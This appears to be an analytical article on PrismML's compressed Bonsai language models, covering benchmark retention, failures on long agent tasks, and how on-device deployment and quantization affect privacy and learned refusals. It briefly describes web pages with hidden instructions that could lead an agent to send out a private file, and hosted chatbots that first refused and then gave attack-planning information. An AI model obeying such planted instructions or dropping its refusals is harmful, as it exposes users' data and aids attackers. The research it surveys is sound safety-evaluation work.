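Bonsai 2 27B, the September release, came only in ternary form. PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* reports that it averaged 83.9 on 20 benchmarks, compared with 85.4 for its base, Qwen3.8 27B. PrismML described this 98.2 percent retention as practically "lossless". The compressed model also slightly outscored the full-precision Qwen3.6 27B, which averaged 83.6 on the same tests.

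Retention for the ternary 27B model in July had been 95 percent, and a change of benchmarks explains little of the increase. PrismML did drop MMMU-Pro, a vision test on which the July model had lost 11 points, its largest loss, and MuSR, on which it had lost 7. Leaving both out of the July results would raise retention only from 94.6 to 95.5 percent. Three categories contain the same benchmarks in both releases, and the newer model retained more in each:

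| Category | Ternary Bonsai 27B, July | Bonsai 2 27B, September |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Tool calling | 92.5% | 97.3% |
| Following instructions | 91.5% | 101.7% |

A figure above 100 percent means the compressed model outscored its base, which could be due to chance or to further training. *Bonsai 2 27B* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes the corresponding figures for low-bit builds from PrismML's model card. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.8 retained 98.7 percent at 17.6 GB, and the 2-bit build retained 84.1 percent at 9.4 GB. On these tests, Bonsai 2 scored almost as well as a build three times its size.

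An outside test found a larger difference. Bartlett (2026), in *Bonsai 2 vs Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 3090*, gave both models 47 requests to sort for an agent. For each request, the model had to choose a tool, a mode and a scope from four options each. Thinking mode was off, unlike in PrismML's tests.

| | Qwen3.8 27B, 4-bit | Bonsai 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 28 | 28 |
| Correct mode | 24 | 27 |
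| Correct scope | 28 | 18 |
| All three correct | 19 | 12 |
| Tokens per second | 42 | 78 |
| Peak memory | 18.5 GB | 8.5 GB |

With 47 requests, chance could account for much of the difference between 19 and 12. The scope errors look more systematic. Scope depends on whether a message refers to earlier conversation, and in 23 of its 29 errors, Bonsai chose general facts when the request involved the current session. A narrow weakness like this hardly affects an average over 20 benchmarks, but it can break an app that relies on that one decision. Bartlett still recommended trying Bonsai 2 for chat on a 12 GB graphics card, where the 4-bit build doesn't fit, and advised people with 24 GB to keep the 4-bit build.

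### Why the average missed the failures in long tasks

Two months later, in its announcement of Bonsai 2.5, PrismML published scores for the earlier Bonsai 2 on tests that it had not included in September. These scores undercut the description "lossless". All the scores in this table come from PrismML.

| Benchmark | Task | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software projects | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
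| DeepSWE v1.1 | Longer software engineering tasks | 30.1 | 0 | 27.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Completing tasks on a command line | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| AppWorld | Operating simulated apps through code | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| τ³-Bench | Customer service with tools | 72.8 | 69.1 | 73.9 |
| BigCodeBench | Writing single functions | 61.5 | 57.2 | 60.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solving single programming problems | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

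Bonsai 2 kept 93 to 96 percent of its base model's score on each of the last three tests. It kept 60 percent overall on the first four, and it solved none of the DeepSWE tasks.

The September suite measured coding with four benchmarks, including the last two in the table. In all four, the model writes one program at a time. The suite's two tool-calling tests were BFCL v3 and τ²-Bench. No benchmark in the suite required a model to explore a project, edit several files, run the tests and repair its own mistakes. In July, PrismML had warned on the ternary model's download page that agentic coding was "not yet a strong target". In its September announcement, however, it listed "long-horizon agentic performance" among the improvements and stated that Bonsai 2 preserved much of the base model's ability in such work. The day after the release, Cornelißen reported one Hacker News user's suspicion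 that PrismML had flattered the model by omitting long agent runs, where rounding errors could accumulate, and the November scores support that suspicion.

Errors add up in agent runs as they do in long reasoning. Suppose again that a single mistake ruins the task, and that an agent needs 50 steps to fix a bug. An agent that succeeds 80.6 percent of the time, as Qwen3.8 did on SWE-bench Verified, must get each step right with probability 0.806^(1/50), or 99.57 percent. Bonsai 2's score of 60.8 percent corresponds to 99.01 percent per step. The table shows the success rates this implies for tasks of other lengths.

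| Steps | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 96% | 91% |
| 50 | 81% | 61% |
| 300 | 27% | 5% |

A benchmark of single steps would show a difference of about half a point, which is easy to mistake for noise, but after 300 steps the original model is more than five times as likely to succeed. The step counts are assumptions, and real agents can notice and correct some errors, but they can also make things worse. A failed command stays in the text that the model reads before its next step, and a model that repeats the command can use up its allowance without making progress. The tests also usually give no credit for a partial fix.

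Averaging hides the problem even when a suite includes a few long tasks. If PrismML had added the first four benchmarks in the November table to its 20 from September, Bonsai 2 would have averaged 76.8 and its base model 82.6. Retention would still have looked high, at 93 percent, even though Bonsai 2 solved none of the DeepSWE tasks.

PrismML acknowledged in November that the previous model had shown "excessive thinking and repetitive loops". Cornelißen reported that one user of the browser demonstration had seen the model get stuck immediately. Another waited more than 38 minutes for a drawing on a laptop with an M1 Pro chip. At the reported 14.2 tokens per second, the model would have generated about 32,000 tokens in that time.

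Compression doesn't cause all of this. For *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) ran a 4-bit build of the base model, which wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before it drew a pelican on a bicycle. The drawing took 21 minutes. Alibaba had set the reasoning effort to its highest level by default. Compression may still make the problem worse. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026), a software company founder who used earlier Qwen models at work reported that infinite loops and invented facts appeared most often in versions compressed to fit consumer graphics cards.

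### What Bonsai 2.5 repaired

Bonsai 2.5 has the same base model, weight format and size as Bonsai 2. *Bonsai 2.5 bringt Coding-Agenten auf den Laptop* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the change was in the further training. PrismML trained the model to interpret the results of tool calls, change course after a failure and keep to its goal over many steps. On the three agentic coding tests, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, retention rose from 63 to 90 percent.

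This is good evidence that a model with three values per weight can handle long agent tasks, since PrismML recovered most of the loss without adding bits. It also means the original compression had damaged skills that the September tests didn't measure, and PrismML had to train for them specifically. Other unmeasured skills may still be damaged. General scores have not improved similarly. LiveCodeBench fell by 0.8 points, and Bonsai 2.5 averaged 82.1 on 16 general benchmarks, compared with 84.3 for the base model.

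Gains on known benchmarks also don't guarantee equal gains elsewhere. The AppWorld score rose from 51.2 to 90.5, and such a large jump could partly reflect training on similar tasks. There is little outside evidence so far. Cornelißen reported that Bonsai 2.5 solved five of the eight long agent tasks in a Hacker News user's private set, the same number as Bonsai 2, but with 17 percent fewer steps and in 29 percent less time. This supports PrismML's claim that the new model works more efficiently, but eight tasks are too few to tell whether it also succeeds more often.

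Other users had mixed results. One used the model as an agent to build a working Tetris clone on a Mac Mini with 24 GB of memory, at 7 to 8 tokens per second. Another asked it for a simple loan calculator on a MacBook Pro, but the model hit the output limit and produced nothing usable.

The advertised 5.9 GB version still needs PrismML's modified llama.cpp. Standard llama.cpp can run a 7.67 GB version, which stores each weight in two bits and uses smaller groups of weights. The commands on the download page, PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-2.5-27B-GGUF*, fetch the larger version.

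### What happened to the 1-bit version

PrismML has not released a new 1-bit language model since July. The three smaller Bonsai 2 models, which PrismML (2026) announced on 15 October, are ternary, and so is Bonsai 2.5. By November, the model menu on the company's website listed no 1-bit language models, only the models from those two releases and an image generator. The older models are still available to download.

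In July, PrismML said it offered both formats to provide "ternary for laptop-class quality, 1-bit for phone-class footprint". It gave no reason in the November announcement for offering only one. Judging by the results, the likely reason is that PrismML now sells its models mainly as agents, and the 1-bit 27B model lost 14 points on tool calling. Ternary weights also take up less space than they did in April because of better packing.

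The change makes the model harder to run on phones. PrismML lists the iPhone among the devices that run Bonsai 2.5, but it published no speed or memory figures for one. A 5.9 GB model would use almost all the memory available to an app. The ternary 9B model is more practical, at roughly 2 GB with tight packing. Comparing it with the 1-bit 27B model, which needs about twice the space, would show how many bits a phone model should have.

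The change also shows in PrismML's advertising. In September, PrismML advertised "9× less memory" on its home page, *Concentrating intelligence*, down from the 14-fold reduction at launch. It still advertised "8× faster", although the 8B model had reached that speedup only in its 1-bit form. Ternary Bonsai 8B runs about five times as fast as the full-precision model on the same Mac.

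## Privacy, safeguards and misuse when the model runs on the device

The company that runs a web chatbot receives every prompt. It can store the text, block the request, replace the model or close the user's account. When Bonsai 8B runs on a phone, the phone does all the computation and PrismML isn't involved. The user gains privacy, but nobody else can intervene if the model gives a harmful answer.

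### What stays on the device

In its launch post, PrismML wrote that systems become more private "because sensitive data no longer has to leave the device". This is true of the model itself, which needs no network connection after the download. A doctor could use it to summarize patient notes without sending them to another company.

When PrismML announced the first 27B model in July, it made the stronger claim that with local agents "the user's data never leaves the machine". That holds only if all the agent's tools are local too. PrismML's documentation points to instructions for connecting the 27B model to other programs through a common standard called MCP (Model Context Protocol), and many of those programs use online services. If an agent reads an email about a medical appointment and looks up the clinic's address online, the email stays on the laptop, but the search company learns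 the clinic's name. Web pages can also contain hidden instructions, and an agent that follows them might send out a private file.

PrismML recommends combining local and cloud models. In September, it described systems in which local models handle sensitive tasks "while escalating selectively to the cloud". These systems need a program to decide which tasks are sensitive, and a task such as checking a long contract can be both private and too hard for the local model. If Bonsai makes the decision, its mistakes can expose private data. Bonsai 2 27B often made errors on similar decisions in Bartlett's sorting test.

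Even when the model runs on the device, the app can save conversations and back them up online. Using the app offline shows whether the model runs locally, but not what the app uploads once it reconnects.

### What a provider can no longer do

When someone sends a request to a hosted chatbot, the provider's filter can block it or the model itself can decline. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks for testing AI agents, counts these two kinds of refusal separately. A downloaded model keeps its own refusals but doesn't include the provider's filter. An app developer can add a filter, but it protects only that app's users.

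PrismML also can't correct a model that people have already downloaded. If it found that Bonsai 8B gave dangerous medical advice, it could publish a better version, but the old one would stay on people's phones. Deleting the original files would not help much, because Hagwell and at least one other user have uploaded copies, as the licence allows. Since PrismML sees no conversations, it would not notice a pattern of misuse or accidents unless someone reported it. The same limits apply to Qwen3-8B and other models with downloadable weights.

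Safeguards on hosted models also fail. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes four covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. The chatbots first refused, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Unlike the publisher of an on-device model, a hosted provider that learns of such a failure can change the service for everyone.

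### What compression does to refusals

Chat models learn during training to decline some harmful requests. Anything Qwen3-8B learned about declining them is stored in its weights, all of which PrismML replaced. In studies of other models, the effect of compression on refusals varies greatly with the method.

For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues had five linguists rate the answers that versions of Llama 3.1 8B gave to 1,067 risky questions. Another language model judged more versions and agreed with the linguists 92 percent of the time. The last column gives scores on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model can identify what is safe.

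| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsafe answers, human rating | Safe answers, model's rating | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 7.4% | 93.1% | 73.9 |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 7.8% | 93.3% | 74.6 |
| 4-bit, QUIP# | not rated | 84.4% | 63.3 |
| 2-bit, AQLM | not rated | 89.0% | 59.8 |
| 2-bit, QUIP# | 13.5% | 84.3% | 54.7 |
| Full precision, refusals deliberately removed | 37.0% | 63.3% | 73.9 |

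The 2-bit QUIP# version gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the original, and its share of gibberish and repetition rose from 0.7 to 6.3 percent. But 2-bit AQLM lost only 4 points and did better than 4-bit QUIP#. On Mistral 7B, AQLM lost 7 points at 2 bits and QUIP# lost 15.

The version without refusals scored the same as the original on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, but gave unsafe answers five times as often. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence that a model still refuses unsafe requests.

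Other quality measures can also fail to show that a compressed model refuses fewer harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In the Q2_K format, which averages about 3 bits per weight, Qwen2.5-7B refused 12 percentage points fewer harmful requests than before, while its main text-quality score rose by 2 points. Mistral 7B refused 11 points fewer. The popular Q4_K_M format changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model, as measured by an automated judge. However, seven of eleven 4-bit versions made with two other methods, AWQ and GPTQ, refused 12 to 68 points fewer with little or no loss of quality. Changes in calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, did not identify the affected versions either.

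In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful answer that had already begun, while Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 35 percent of jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around refusals, compared with 45 percent at full precision. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

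Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount in random patterns. Individual patterns moved the results in both directions but had almost no effect on average. The changes at 4 bits therefore came from the particular rounding errors, and neither the number of bits nor the loss in text prediction indicated which way a model's results would move. None of the 8-bit versions showed a significant change. Kaya advises comparing every compressed model with its original.

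There is less evidence on bias and truthfulness at very low precision. Kharinaev and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Qwen chat models in which social biases largely stayed the same but truthfulness fell significantly at 2 bits. In *The model you audit is not the model you ship*, Ferrara (2026) reports testing how compression affects bias in several models, including Qwen3.6-27B, the base of the first Bonsai 27B. Ferrara objects that developers evaluate the full-precision model but rarely recheck the compressed one that people use.

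Users can also weaken refusals by compressing the KV cache, which some Bonsai users do to fit longer texts into memory. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3 percent of harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 65.0 percent with a 4-bit cache and 34.7 percent with a 2-bit cache. Although Llama's overall refusal rate barely changed at 4 bits, it answered 5 percent of the requests it had refused at full precision, and Mistral 7B answered 20 percent of those it had refused. The researchers tested eleven models and found no cache precision that was safe for all of them.

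### Whether Bonsai still refuses

These results can't be applied directly to Bonsai. The studies of weights tested nothing below two bits, and Kaya did not test models that a company had trained further to suit their low-bit weights, as PrismML probably did. Rounding to one bit typically produces errors about six times as large as those from good 4-bit rounding, so the damage could be severe. Further training could then repair it or make it worse.

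*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of pruning, suggests that Bonsai's training data would determine how reliably it refuses unsafe prompts. Researchers removed layers from small language models and then retrained them. The models refused 66 to 97 percent of unsafe prompts before pruning and 29 to 51 percent afterwards. Retraining restored a Qwen model's original behaviour when the data included safety examples. Without them, the retrained model refused 50 percent of unsafe prompts, compared with 97 percent originally. It also refused only 6 percent of harmless prompts, down from 51 percent, so many users would have found it more helpful. PrismML has not disclosed whether its training data included safety examples.

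Neither PrismML's model card for Bonsai 8B nor the launch post includes a safety evaluation. The limitations listed on the card are the lack of 1-bit hardware, the estimated power use on phones and the steady improvement of full-precision models. According to bopi-bot's summary, the ten benchmarks in the technical paper all measure ability. So do those in the tables PrismML published with the 27B models, including the November release. Nobody appears to have published a test of how often any Bonsai model refuses harmful requests. The Hacker News user who asked about Tiananmen Square got a refusal, so at least one learned refusal seems to have survived compression, but a refusal on a politically taboo subject is poor evidence of how the model handles questions about poisons or self-harm.

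A proper test would be cheap, since Qwen3-8B and Bonsai 8B are both public. The tester would give both models the same several hundred harmful and harmless requests. In Kaya's main test, even 8-bit versions changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts while the overall rate barely moved, so a handful of changed answers would prove nothing. The harmless requests matter because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a public index that tests models on both kinds of request.

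Bonsai 1.7B should probably be tested first, because safety failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models in a 2026 study by Park, Kim and Lee, cited by Kaya. If a test did find damage, PrismML could try published remedies. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to patch the safety of a quantized model, and *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes a way to protect the weights that matter most for safety.

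### How much risk Bonsai adds

Accidental loss of refusals mainly endangers ordinary users, such as a teenager who asks about self-harm and gets instructions instead of support. Someone determined to misuse a model does not need such an accident, because people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. The risk of deliberate misuse depends more on what the model can do than on whether it still refuses.

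Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that we should judge the risk of an open model by what it adds to existing technology, such as web search and other models. By that standard, Bonsai 8B adds very little. Qwen3-8B was already free and is more capable, and a 4-bit version of it runs on the same iPhone. Bonsai scored close to chance on graduate-level science questions, so its advice would be unreliable for anyone planning an attack that requires expertise.

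Bonsai 8B's speed could help with simple bulk tasks, such as writing scam messages. At 131 tokens per second, a Mac could write about 57,000 messages of 200 tokens a day. With a 4-bit version of Qwen3-8B, it could write at most 25,000, which is already more than most scammers could use. Finding victims and getting past spam filters would still be harder than writing the messages.

The 27B models pose a more serious misuse risk because they can carry out long tasks, and Bonsai 2.5 fixes software bugs nearly as well as its base model. But the base model is also public, and its 4-bit version runs on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Compression extends access to the much larger group of people with an ordinary laptop, though a skilled attacker could probably afford to buy or rent the card.

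The concern grows with the size of the model. An open model with 400 billion weights would need 800 GB at full precision and about 260 GB in a typical 4-bit build, so it would normally run on a server. At Bonsai 2's 1.76 bits per weight it would need 88 GB, which fits on a desktop with 128 GB of memory. PrismML has not released a language model of that size, and it's not known whether its method would work as well on one.

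Researchers and governments disagree about whether to restrict open models. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring the risks instead. In a 2023 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the risks of openly releasing some future models could outweigh the benefits, partly because nobody can reverse a release. PrismML, which has a commercial interest in local models, argues for them on the grounds of privacy, offline use and cost. Ferrara, who criticizes the lack of testing, also credits compression with making local AI affordable.

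For Bonsai 8B, the benefits to ordinary users look larger than the added risk of misuse. A refusal test is still worthwhile, and will matter more as PrismML compresses more capable models. The company has the most control before release, when it can still retrain or withhold the model.
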